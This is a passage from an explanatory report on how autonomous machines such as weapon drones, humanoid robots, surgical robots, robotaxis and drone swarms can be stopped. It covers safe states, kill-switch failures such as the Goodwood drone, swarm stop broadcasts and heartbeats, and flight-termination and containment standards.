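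The evidence that people died is stronger than the evidence that the drones acted autonomously. McAuliffe notes reports that people had programmed the drones in advance, which casts doubt on whether the drones selected their own targets. A drone that flies to preset coordinates and explodes is closer to a shell than to an autonomous weapon. If Kokhanovskyy's description is right, separating lawful targets from everyone else depended almost entirely on the choice of area, so the planner had to be sure that only enemy fighters were in the field and that none of them would surrender before the drones arrived.

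Less public detail is available about the Swedish test. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone bombed a target it had picked, and that it relied on a map drawn by a human. The map was a pre-launch limit if it marked the only zone where the drone was allowed to attack, but not if it only helped the drone navigate. If it marked each permitted target, the software had little left to choose. A single trade-press account of one successful strike supports the claim that the method can work, but it can't show how often the drone would respect its limits in combat.

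### Why an area is unlike a missile's target

The comparison with missiles is strongest when the target, such as a bridge, stays the same after launch. It is weaker for an area where the people and vehicles can change, as they did around the fuel truck in the earlier example.

The risk depends on how busy the place is and how much time has passed since a person last looked at it. If people arrive at random but at a steady average rate, a standard formula gives the chance that nobody new has come:

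chance of no new arrival = e^(−arrival rate × time)

Suppose a customer reaches a petrol station every three minutes on average. The chance that at least one new customer arrives during 20 seconds of terminal guidance is about 11%. Over a 14-kilometre flight at 25 metres per second, which takes a little over nine minutes, it is about 95%. In a remote field that somebody visits once every two days, the chance that someone arrives is only 0.3% over nine minutes and 8% over four hours.

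Supporters can fairly answer that a planner can predict these risks and choose another target. The same problem also arises with missiles. A cruise missile that flies 1,000 kilometres at 800 kilometres per hour is in the air for 75 minutes, during which people may enter the building it will strike. Time without human control therefore does not by itself distinguish an autonomous drone from weapons that armed forces already use.

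An autonomous search adds uncertainty about which object the weapon will strike. The missile's planner can study one building and estimate who will be inside, but the drone's planner must anticipate everything in the area that might match the target type, including objects that arrive later and enemy decoys. Averages also fail when something unusual happens. If shelling closes a road, a normally empty field may fill with families looking for another way out.

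Pre-launch limits are therefore a good substitute for a live abort when the weapon operates for only a few minutes, in a small, empty area, against objects that civilians don't use and wouldn't be mistaken for. An attack on a warship on the open sea can meet those conditions, but an attack on a petrol station in a city does not, even if the software recognises the fuel tanks accurately.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also objects that pre-launch limits can leave nobody accountable. International criminal law generally requires intent, and a commander who selects a category of target may not intend, or even foresee, the death of a particular person. The reply that existing law already binds the commander is convincing if investigators can establish what limits the commander set and whether the weapon stayed within them. At Zaporizhzhia they could do so only because a drone's computer survived the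 explosion and its makers had not encrypted it.

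## Is a stopped machine a safe machine?

Overrides leave machines in different conditions, and a condition that is safe for one machine can be dangerous for another. A relay leaves a drone without power, a monitor leaves an aircraft circling, and a self-deactivation timer may leave an unexploded warhead in a field. The four views on who or what should have the last word differ partly because the people who hold them have different machines in mind.

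A stop is easiest to trust when the stopped machine stays safe without power or computation. A robot arm with spring-applied brakes holds its position through a power cut or software crash. Other machines are safe only while some of their parts keep working, so the override has to keep those parts running.

### Safe states for six machines

| Machine | What happens if the power goes off | Usual safe state | What that state needs |
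|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | The brakes close and hold it | Motionless, brakes on | Working brakes |
| Two-legged robot | It falls over | Standing still | Power, sensors and balancing software |
| Multirotor drone | It drops | Landed on clear ground | Power and flight control until it lands |
| Driverless car | It loses the means to drive out of the way | Stationary, away from traffic | Brakes, plus working driving software if it has to move aside |
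| Boat | It drifts | Holding its position, clear of other vessels | Engine, steering and a position sensor |
| Surgical cutting tool | Cutting ends, but any bleeding continues | Tool still, cutting energy off | A steady arm and a surgeon ready to take over |

A drone that loses power 50 metres up falls for 3.2 seconds and hits the ground at about 31 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. If it was flying at 12 metres per second, it lands about 38 metres further on, where the operator may not be able to see who is underneath. A boat that loses power gives people more time, but a current of 1 metre per second carries it 600 metres in ten minutes, possibly into a shipping lane.

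Many safe states are also temporary. A hovering drone is safe until its battery runs down, and a car stopped in a traffic lane is safe until a driver behind fails to notice it. Designers therefore have to decide how long the machine can wait and what happens if nobody has arrived by then.

### A humanoid that has to stay switched on

A walking robot falls when its power is cut, but factory safety standards generally treat a machine as safe once its power is off. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this mismatch the fail-passive gap. The four Siemens engineers built a conventional safety system around a humanoid to find out how far they could apply the existing standards.

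The robot is a Unitree G1, which walks between two stations in a 3-by-1.5-metre workspace and moves a one-inch cube. Conveyors close off most of the workspace, and a light curtain guards the open side. If anything interrupts the light curtain, or somebody presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller outside the robot sends it a stop message by radio. A program on the robot's computer then commands the balancing software to bring the robot to a standing halt. The robot also halts if it stops receiving radio messages from the controller. It can't resume until a person acknowledges the stop on a screen.

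The last part of this chain is difficult to rate. In the Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, the sensing part has about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the controller has 5, and the two contactors that cut the power have about 1.5. The total of 7.4 easily meets performance level e. Instead of contactors, the humanoid has an ordinary commercial computer and the manufacturer's balancing program, and nobody has established a failure rate for either. Ding and colleagues therefore can't calculate a total for the whole chain, and they don't claim a safety rating for the complete system. They also leave out the robot's own laser-based obstacle stop, because they haven't established how reliable it is.

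The team measured how long a stop takes. The light curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, and reading its signal takes up to 10 more. The controller takes up to 40 milliseconds, the radio link normally up to 39, and reception on the robot up to 20. The robot then takes between 0.3 and 1 second to halt, which is most of the total.

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. That figure corresponds to the normal radio delay, but the link's watchdog can wait up to 192 milliseconds before it triggers, which brings the total to almost 1.3 seconds.

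Their tests of a lost link support the higher figure. They interrupted communication in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point, and tried each three times. The robot came to a balanced standstill in all twelve trials, taking 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in about one such stop in five could still pass all twelve by luck.

The extra fifth of a second affects where the light curtain has to go. The relevant standard, ISO 13855, uses this rule:

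minimum distance = walking speed × stopping time + an allowance for reaching through the curtain

It sets the walking speed at 1.6 metres per second. Before the allowance is added, a stop of 1.1 seconds requires about 1.8 metres between the curtain and the hazard, and a stop of 1.3 seconds requires about 2.1 metres. Both distances exceed the shorter side of the workspace. The robot may also be walking towards the person, which increases the required distance further. Ding and colleagues propose limiting the robot's speed and fixing the points it may walk to.

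Braking harder might not shorten the stop. The robot can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but with one foot in the air it usually has to finish the step first. A more abrupt halt can push it further off balance than its software can correct, causing the fall that the stop was meant to avoid.

As one remedy, Ding and colleagues discuss a neural network that continually predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and triggers a fallback before a safe stop becomes impossible. This is the same idea as run-time assurance, but with a learned monitor instead of one engineers can verify. It could prevent some falls, but it produces only a probability estimate, and certification requires evidence about how the monitor itself fails.

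Even the stop category is uncertain. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the halt to category 1, but their robot keeps its power on so that it can stand, which looks more like category 2. They say a firm classification would require tests of the robot's internal stopping behaviour. They have not yet published how far the robot travels before it stops at different speeds, or how often the system stops it for no reason.

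### The standard that is still in draft

No published ISO standard covers the safety of factory robots that have to balance. According to ISO's proposal for a new one, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, the industrial robot standard doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the service robot standard doesn't address factories.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. It was a working draft in June 2025. A year later ISO listed it as a committee draft, which the committee was reviewing and could still change. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, gives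 a target publication date of about May 2028 and calls that schedule fast for a standard.

Even when finished, the standard won't cover many of the places where companies hope to sell humanoids. It applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it leaves out robots in homes and hospitals. It also excludes robots that a person steers by remote control the whole time. A second part will cover complete installations, where light curtains and emergency stops are usually added.

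Manufacturers know about the problem. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told a trade show in 2025 that the industry lacked even a basic red-button emergency stop, according to Tech Briefs (2025). She also said no humanoid was yet "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people without touching the same objects. Agility had an interest in the new standard, since one of its employees was leading the American work on it, but her criticism also applied to the robot Agility was selling. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and fewer dealt with standards.

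### Holding still inside a kidney

A surgical robot can usually stop without falling or hitting anybody, but its tool may be inside a patient. Pulling the tool out automatically could tear tissue, so the better immediate response is to hold it still and switch off whatever makes it cut.

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that works this way. It removes tumours from model kidneys made of gel. One arm cuts with an electrically powered needle, and the other lifts the tumour with a suction cup. A neural network estimates the tumour's position from a camera's view of the surface, and the robot tries to leave 6 millimetres of healthy tissue around it.

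The main safeguard is that the arm doesn't move until a human supervisor approves each planned cut, which the robot displays on a screen. If the supervisor rejects the plan, the robot takes a new picture and plans again. This happened 20 times during eight operations totaling 77 cuts.

The next safeguard limits the tool's speed to 60 millimetres per second in open space, 5 near tissue and 2 while cutting. At 2 millimetres per second, the tool would take 3 seconds to cross the 6-millimetre margin, and Kilmer and colleagues count those 3 seconds as the time the supervisor has to respond.

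The supervisor can end a cut by shutting down the program that sends movement commands. The arms then make a controlled stop without waiting for the planning software to finish its current step. An assistant can also make the arms reject all outside commands, while they support their own weight and hold the tools in place. Neither action switches off the cutting current, because the power unit isn't programmable. The assistant has to unplug the unit's cable, so a complete stop takes two actions.

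The 3-second window is also a best case. It assumes that the tool starts 6 millimetres from the tumour, but in the eight operations the closest cut came within 2.2 millimetres on average. From there, a tool that turned towards the tumour would reach it in about 1.1 seconds. The supervisor may not notice the error, since healthy tissue hides the tumour during the deeper cuts. Kilmer and colleagues point out that surgeons often learn of a cut into a tumour only when laboratory results come back hours or days later.

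In their comparison tests, a simpler version of the robot, which took one picture at the start and never updated it, failed in all four operations. The supervisor halted one because the cutting needle came visibly too close to the suction cup. In the other three, the robot cut into the tumour. The version with updated pictures removed all eight tumours without an emergency halt, so accurate perception did more to protect the tumour boundary than the ability to stop.

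A gel kidney doesn't bleed, so these tests can't establish how long a robot could safely hold still in a patient. Surgeons generally clamp the kidney's blood supply before removing a tumour, which leaves the kidney without fresh blood until they finish. The robot already took about 12 minutes per tumour, while a surgeon on the same models took under 4. In a patient, a halted robot would need a surgeon at the table who could take over quickly.

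### The Cruise car that moved again

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, but struck her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, then pulled forward to get out of the traffic and dragged the woman trapped under it about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries. The car stopped only because her body made a wheel slip and the software detected that the car wasn't moving normally. Without the wheel slip, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software never recognised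 that somebody was trapped, although a side camera had her legs in view throughout.

The car was carrying out its post-collision routine. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software chose whether to stay put or pull over by estimating what the car had hit, which part of the car had hit it and how severe the collision was. It classified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent found the software made this decision because it was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was.

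Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman objects that the term is too strong, because under the usual definition a vehicle need only reach a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car had already stopped when it began the manoeuvre that worsened the injuries.

Koopman suggests that public anger over robotaxis blocking the streets may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that cleared the road quickly. That is reasonable after a scraped door, but dragging a trapped person is far worse than blocking a lane. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the car should pull over only when the chance that someone is trapped is below about one in a thousand. The Cruise car had just hit something that its software treated as possibly a pedestrian and had then lost track of it, so there was no basis for assuming the chance was that low.

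Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again, so nobody had time to overrule its decision. Koopman thinks that the car should have waited briefly for them, and that no car should move after a collision until the position of everyone nearby is known, including anyone underneath.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The update corrected how the software responded to a collision, a narrower change than requiring a person's approval before the car moves.

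California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, the state said, the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the day after the accident. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, later penalised Cruise through a consent order for incomplete crash reports, two of which omitted the dragging.

### Robotaxis and drone boats that stayed put

A stopped machine can also cause harm, especially when many stop at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests during the power cut that a backlog formed.

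The main reported harm was congestion, which is far less serious than the harm in the Cruise accident, but a blocked street can also delay an ambulance. Waymo suspended its service during the disruption. It then said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

Stopping to wait for a person is a sensible safe state for a single car that can't proceed on its own, but it works less well for a fleet. If ten staff each take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 20 requests a minute. If 200 cars send requests at once, the last one waits ten minutes in the road.

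At sea, other vessels may not expect a boat to stop. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and a second had run into its side and vaulted over its deck. Some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. He was rescued. Reuters attributed the incidents to both software failures and human error, and reported that the Pentagon had paused a contract for some of the control software.

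A fault caused the stall, but a stop command that left a boat idling in the path of others would create the same danger, so somebody must also tell nearby machines to keep clear. The towing accident supports a different precaution, isolating the engine before anyone attaches a line, as factory workers isolate a machine before reaching into it.

### When a milder response is worth certifying

Companies that build mobile robots have a commercial reason to avoid full stops, because each one interrupts work. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the robot safety company FORT Robotics, argues that a humanoid should slow down, change its route or pause where possible. He wants a site-wide controller to restrict robots in crowded areas, and wants a robot that is about to lose its balance to warn people and machines nearby.

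Bivans is right that cutting power to a walking robot can be more dangerous than the original problem. But his company stands to gain from more elaborate safety systems, and he gives no measurements of how well the graded responses work. Those responses would also depend on more sensors, more software and a wireless network, any of which may have failed.

If a graded response does no harm when it works, it is better than a full stop under this condition:

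chance that it fails × harm if it fails < expected harm from the full stop

In an invented example, a humanoid robot is walking beside a worker. Cutting its power would make it fall, injuring the worker one time in five. A controlled stop fails once in a hundred attempts, and half of those failures cause an equally serious injury, so the controlled stop is forty times safer. If the nearest person is 5 metres away, cutting the power is the better choice, because the falling robot will probably damage only itself, whereas a robot that failed to stop could still walk over and hurt somebody.

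The best response can therefore depend on decisions people make before the machine starts, such as where it will operate. A hardware stop is acceptable for a drone that flies only over empty ground, a humanoid that works well away from people, or a driverless car on a closed test track. In a crowded factory or on a city street, the last layer has to include some software that still works after the AI has failed.

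Certifying that software is expensive, mainly because of the evidence it requires. A manufacturer needs about 3,000 controlled stops in a row without a fall to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a thousand fails (the rule of three). At ten minutes per trial, that takes 500 hours. The trials would have to include stops in mid-stride, with a load and on a slippery floor, and a new version of the balancing software could make the results out of date. The manufacturer would also need a safety-rated computer on the robot, which the G1 lacks, and evidence of how the computer and the balancing program behave when they fail.

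Designers can shorten the part of the stop that needs power. A humanoid could lower itself to the floor and then switch off its motors, and the Army team similarly proposed a controlled landing for its drones. A separate timer could cut the power if the robot took too long. The robot would still need its balancing software for a few seconds, but once it was lying down it could stay there safely even with a flat battery.

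## Does the stop command reach every machine?

A well-chosen safe state doesn't help if the command to enter it never arrives. In a factory, the command travels a few metres along a wire, and a break in the wire stops the machine. A drone depends on a radio message, which a hill, a badly aimed antenna or another transmitter can block. The sender may not know the message failed until the drone keeps flying.

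### The runaway drone at Goodwood

On 4 July 2019 the company Alauda Racing demonstrated a 95-kilogram electric drone, a scale version of a planned racing aircraft, at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The drone had no AI, and a pilot flew it with a handheld transmitter. But its kill switch worked by radio, as one on an AI-directed drone would have to.

*Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a drone flight watched by about 200 guests, most of them on a roof terrace, while some 35,000 people attended a public event about two kilometres away. Roughly 65 seconds after take-off, the drone levelled out without a command from the pilot. The pilot told the colleague standing next to him, who tried to trigger the kill switch from a laptop, but it had no effect.

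The drone's software was designed to hold the last throttle setting and keep the aircraft level if the control link failed, to give the pilot time to regain contact. The drone was climbing when the link failed, so it kept climbing for more than four minutes. It reached about 8,000 feet, in airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, before its battery ran down. Nobody was hurt when it fell into a wheat field 40 metres from occupied houses and about 700 metres outside its permitted area.

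The battery could power the drone for only eight minutes, which limited how far it could go. The AAIB also mentions a 25-kilogram fixed-wing drone, carrying enough fuel for 90 hours, that flew away during a test in Latvia in May 2020. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's international airport during the search, and the drone turned up in a tree 13 days after take-off.

### Why the kill switch may have failed

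The Goodwood kill switch had its own battery and its own radio frequency, and its relay could cut the power to the flight controller. But the relay needed power to open, so a flat battery or a broken wire would leave the drone flying. The relay in the US Army's kill switch also does not respond to a lost link, but a light warns the operator. The Goodwood switch sent no signal back, so it could have failed at any time after take-off without the crew knowing.

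The kill switch had worked when the crew checked it on the ground that morning. The day before, they had surveyed radio reception by carrying the drone's control box to the edges of the flying area, but they tested only the pilot's link, not the kill switch. The box was also outside the drone, so the survey couldn't show whether the aluminium frame would block the signal.

The company had built the kill switch's receiver on a prototyping board, which is meant for testing circuits, and connected the parts with jumper wires. If any one wire had failed, the switch would have stopped working. An expert who inspected the electronics for the AAIB found that they failed every class of the industry's assembly standard, including the class for non-critical products.

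The AAIB could not establish exactly why the pilot lost control, but thought the likely cause was either radio interference or a failure of the onboard electronics. It is even less clear why the kill switch failed. Investigators found its relay and a battery lead detached from the board in the wreck, but the impact may have knocked them loose, and the switch worked again after they reattached both.

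A single cause could have disabled both systems, because the flight controller and the kill switch's receiver shared a box. The company had moved that box from another drone after a hard landing the previous day, without inspecting it in detail. Separate frequencies protect against a transmitter that interferes with only one of them, but not against loose parts in a shared box.

Williams (2021), in *A perspective on the Alauda drone crash at Goodwood Festival of Speed*, considers the radio explanation from an electronics engineer's point of view. The pilot's transmitter was set to a hundredth of the power the company had used in Australia, which by itself cuts the range to about a tenth. It also used a frequency next to a band where mobile phones transmit, sometimes at 200 times its power. A guest's phone could therefore have drowned out the pilot's signal, though nobody has shown that one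 did.

Williams thought interference with the kill switch was less likely because most devices in its band transmit weakly and briefly. But a kill code sent only once may coincide with another transmission. Repeating the code helps unless the interference is continuous.

The company had wired the relay this way so that a faulty kill switch would not bring down a healthy drone. The AAIB argues that it would have been safer to cut the power automatically as soon as the control link failed, and to use a relay that opens when it loses power. The AAIB is clearly right about this flight, because the flying area was supposed to be empty and there were people and airliners beyond it. Over a crowd, however, the AAIB's design could cause a fatal accident after only a brief radio fault.

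In a report to the UK's Civil Aviation Authority 48 days after the accident, the company said that the crew had deliberately not used the kill switch because the drone was over the spectators. The chief pilot later confirmed that this wasn't what had happened, and the company couldn't establish where the account had come from.

### The 45-metre buffer

Even a working kill switch might have dropped the drone in the wrong place. The plan included a buffer 45 metres wide beside the flying area, and the viewing platform was another 30 metres away. From the maximum permitted height of 20 metres, a drone without power takes about 2.02 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance, and keeps moving forwards at its original speed. To land inside the buffer, a drone at the edge of the flying area must lose power within this time:

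time to react = buffer width ÷ speed − fall time

| Speed towards the platform | Distance covered during the fall | Time to react | Total distance if the reaction takes 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m/s (the permitted limit) | 22 m | 2.1 s | 44 m |
| 16.7 m/s (the speed in the company's plan) | 34 m | 0.7 s | 67 m |
| 25 m/s (the highest estimated on the day) | 50 m | none | 100 m |

The two-second reaction time comes from European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance that did not yet apply. With that reaction time, the drone would have stayed inside the buffer by one metre at the permitted speed. At 25 metres per second, it would have landed beyond the buffer from the fall alone, and past the platform after adding the two-second reaction.

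The original calculations by the company and the Civil Aviation Authority allowed no reaction time. A two-second reaction time was also optimistic for this crew, because the pilot had to notice the fault and tell his colleague, who then had to enter a command on the laptop.

### Broadcasting a stop to 100 drones

For a swarm, the operator needs the stop to reach every member, so even a small chance of missing each drone matters. Suppose 100 drones are in the air and each independently misses 10% of the broadcasts, an invented figure. A single broadcast misses ten drones on average and reaches all 100 only about three times in 100,000. The operator's equipment should therefore repeat it:

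chance that every drone receives the stop = (1 − miss rate^number of broadcasts)^number of drones

The probability that every drone receives the stop command is 0.37 after two broadcasts, 0.90 after three, 0.99 after four and 0.9999 after six. The Army's ground station sends about 6.67 messages a second, so six broadcasts take 0.9 seconds. At this miss rate, a swarm ten times as large needs only one more broadcast for the same probability.

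Confirming that the stop worked takes longer than delivering it, because replies sent at the same moment collide, as they did in the Army's test. If a station picked up four random replies per round from a swarm of 100, it would need about 19 seconds on average to hear from every drone, although the stop might have reached them all within the first second. Giving each drone its own reply slot avoids these collisions. Until a drone's confirmation arrives, the operator has to assume that it is still flying.

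### Stopping when the heartbeat ceases

A swarm can also stop without receiving a command. The ground station regularly sends a "continue" signal, called a heartbeat, and any drone that misses several in a row stops. The swarm therefore stops if the transmitter fails or the signal is blocked.

The difficulty is choosing how many missed beats should trigger the stop. At 6.67 beats a second, the station sends each drone 4,000 beats in ten minutes. If the drones again miss 10% of them independently, the number of false stops is approximately:

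false stops = beats × drones × 0.9 × 0.1^missed beats

The factor 0.9 is there because a new run of missed beats can begin only after a drone has received one.

| Missed beats before a stop | False stops among 100 drones in ten minutes | Delay before the stop | Distance flown at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 360 | 0.45 s | 9 m |
| 6 | about 0.4 | 0.9 s | 18 m |
| 15 | almost none | 2.25 s | 45 m |

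The figure of 360 false stops applies only if the drones resume flying after each one. If each stop causes a crash, a three-beat rule would destroy about 97 of the 100 drones within ten minutes. Waiting for six missed beats causes a false stop roughly every half-hour, which is tolerable if the drones hover and then resume, but not if they fall. Waiting for fifteen almost eliminates false stops, but by then a drone has flown the full width of the Goodwood buffer and still has to brake or come down.

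A designer can set several thresholds. The drones could slow down after three missed beats, hover after six and land after fifteen. The most frequent false alarms would then only slow the drones slightly.

### Jamming and other shared causes

These calculations assume that messages are missed independently of one another, but the Army's heartbeat dropped out for up to a few seconds at a time. A three-second gap is twenty missed beats in a row. If misses were independent, a drone that misses 10% of its beats would miss even fifteen in a row only about once in five million years.

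In practice, messages are often lost several in a row because the cause of the loss lasts. A drone behind a building misses message after message until it comes out, and so do the drones flying beside it.

The assumption that messages are lost independently fails most completely under jamming. A jammer transmits noise on the swarm's frequency, so every receiver within its range misses the stop command for as long as the noise lasts. Repeating the command during that time does not make it more likely to get through.

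Suppose that in 1% of emergencies, interference blocks the whole band from start to finish. In the other 99%, six broadcasts still reach every drone with a probability of 0.9999, so the overall chance of success is just under 99%. Sending six hundred broadcasts instead of six would barely raise it.

A better backup would fail for different reasons than the main link. It could use a very different frequency, or a second transmitter on the far side of the flying area. Spreading a signal over a wider band also makes it harder to jam, though a strong enough jammer can still block it.

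Under a lost-heartbeat rule, a machine stops when it no longer receives a regular signal from its controller, so jamming triggers the stop instead of blocking it. This is useful for a light show over a closed field, but it also lets an enemy stop a drone by jamming it, which is one reason some weapons fly without a link.

### Passing the stop from drone to drone

If some drones are out of the ground station's range, the others can relay the command. In the simplest method, called flooding, each drone repeats a stop command to its neighbours the first time it receives it. Each command carries a number so that the drones can recognise copies and don't repeat them. Marshall and Everson note that the Army's radios could form such a relaying network, but they left that feature for later work.

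A stop command takes time to spread when drones relay it to one another. In a ten-by-ten grid of drones, where each can reach only the drones directly in front, behind, left and right of it, a command sent to a drone in one corner would need 18 relays to reach the opposite corner. At 0.15 seconds per relay, that would take 2.7 seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 54 metres. A command sent to a drone near the middle would need at most 10 relays, or 1.5 seconds, to reach every drone.

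The shape of the swarm also affects how reliably the stop command spreads. Suppose each transmission fails 10% of the time. In the square, an interior drone has four neighbours. If all four have the command and send it once, the drone misses every copy once in 10,000 times. A corner drone has two neighbours and misses both copies once in 100 times. If the same 100 drones fly in single file, every relay has to work in turn, and the command travels from one end to the other about three times in 100,000. Sending it three times at each relay raises the chance to about 91%.

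A drone must also pass the stop command on before it stops. If the kill switch cuts power to the radio, the first drone to receive the command can't relay it, and the drones behind it may never receive it. A relay radio with its own battery avoids this. A drone falling from 50 metres would then have time to repeat the command about 20 times.

If all the neighbours repeat the message at the same time, however, their transmissions collide. Designers can add a short random delay to each relay, but this slows the spread. Relaying also means that any drone that sends a stop by mistake can bring down all 100, unless the others can check that the message came from the operator.

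### Drones cut off from the rest

A swarm can split without the operator noticing. Suppose 30 drones from a swarm of 100 fly behind a ridge, where they can communicate only with one another. The operator sends a stop command, and only the other 70 drones stop. If the designers built the swarm to survive losses, the software on the 30 may treat the lost contact as the loss of 70 members and continue the mission.

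The heartbeat has to come from the operator's station and carry the time the station sent it. A heartbeat between neighbours isn't enough, because the 30 drones keep receiving beats from one another. They may pass on the station's beat, but they must not be able to create a new one. Behind the ridge, the latest beat grows older, and each drone stops when the beat's age passes a limit. All the drones measure from the same time stamp, so they stop almost together if their clocks agree.

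The age limit has to allow for normal relaying. In the ten-by-ten square, a beat can already be 2.7 seconds old when it reaches the far corner. Allowing for six missed beats raises the limit to 3.6 seconds, in which time a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 72 metres. Relaying lets the operator reach drones farther away, but it lengthens the time before a cut-off drone stops.

Somebody then has to decide what stopping means for the cut-off drones. Hovering gives the link time to recover but drains the battery. Climbing may restore contact over the ridge but could take the drones into the path of other aircraft. A reasonable compromise is to hover for ten seconds and then land, if the ground below is likely to be clear.

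If the groups meet again, some drones will have received the stop while others still have an older permission to fly, so the stop has to override the permission and stay in force until the operator deliberately clears it. Clearing the stop for only some of the drones needs care. On the Army's panel, an operator who wants to restore some disabled drones has to use a switch that briefly restores all of them. This does little harm there, because restoring power doesn't restart the motors. In a swarm that stops by hovering, however, the same switch could briefly set every drone moving again.

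### Flight termination on US test ranges

Missile and rocket engineers have dealt with lost commands for decades by fitting a flight termination system, which can shut down the engine, fire an explosive charge or open a parachute to end the flight. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), usually called RCC 319, is the reference for US test ranges and sets minimum requirements for airborne and ground equipment.

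Under RCC 319, the range's own safety staff control the termination system unless the range waives this requirement. The team flying the vehicle needs their approval to activate it. The range also assigns the radio frequency, usually 421, 425 or 428 MHz. At Goodwood, the person at the laptop worked for the company that had built the drone, which had chosen a frequency for the pilot's link that UK rules did not allow for airborne use.

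The standard also requires the system to work throughout the part of the flight that the safety staff are responsible for. Engineers must analyse the radio link, the battery's capacity and any single fault that could disable the system, and its components go through vibration, shock and temperature tests. Alauda had done none of those three tests on the Goodwood circuit boards.

Builders may propose a different technical solution if the range agrees that it is equally safe, and they can request a waiver for a requirement they can't meet. RCC 319 discourages permanent waivers and requires a review of each one before every flight.

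The standard also covers autonomous flight termination units, which track the vehicle from on board and end the flight if it breaks preset limits. They need no radio command, so jamming the command link can't prevent the termination. But they are in effect geofence monitors with a more drastic response, and they have the same weaknesses.

Requirements this demanding suit a missile better than a hundred cheap drones. US rules for commercial space launches recognise two grades of flight safety system, "highly reliable" and "reduced reliability", but choosing the lower grade may save little. Under guidance in the Federal Register (2025), builders of reduced-reliability systems should still write component-level design and test details similar to those in RCC 319, and ensure that no credible fault increases the risk to the public.

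### Containment rules in Europe

European drone rules start from where an aircraft may come down. Authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024) sorts operations into six levels by how much assurance they need and recommends safety objectives for each.

The planner draws three zones. The drone is supposed to stay in the first, the flight geography. If it strays into the surrounding contingency volume, the crew or the software tries to bring it back. These two zones together form the operational volume. The third zone, the ground risk buffer, surrounds the operational volume and is where a drone can come down after its flight is terminated. *COR*, the UK CAA's version of these requirements, has separate criteria for staying inside the operational volume, ending the flight when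 the drone leaves it, and sizing the buffer.

A simple rule sets the buffer's width equal to the drone's height above the ground. At Goodwood this would have given a buffer of 20 metres, but the drone would have travelled 22 metres horizontally if it had fallen while flying at its permitted speed. The rule leaves more margin for slower or higher flights. A drone in free fall from 100 metres stays within a 100-metre buffer at any horizontal speed up to about 22 metres per second.

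Planners can replace the simple rule with an analysis. Under EASA (2023), the analysis must account for factors including wind, system delays and the drone's behaviour once containment begins, such as opening a parachute. A parachute can make the buffer larger. A drone descending from 100 metres at 5 metres per second takes 20 seconds to land, and a wind of 8 metres per second carries it 160 metres in that time. The parachute softens the impact, but the drone could land anywhere in a much larger area.

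EASA also limits which faults may let a drone escape. Its *Means of compliance with SC Light UAS Medium Risk 01 UAS.2511 containment* sets the basic rule that no probable failure of the drone or of any external system supporting it may take it outside the operational volume. EASA's *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511* (2021) sets stricter conditions where the neighbouring area is much riskier. No single failure may then take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer, and developers must follow an accepted method for any software whose errors could do so.

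A separate kill switch can satisfy the single-failure rule, and EASA proposed a route to compliance based purely on flight termination because several applicants were already relying on it. But a single fault must not disable both the kill switch and the flight controller. If one jolt could have done so in the Goodwood box, the design would have failed despite its two batteries and two frequencies.

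iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* notes that a draft European standard for termination systems excludes IT security. The draft also excludes activation by visual observers, which the Goodwood crew relied on.

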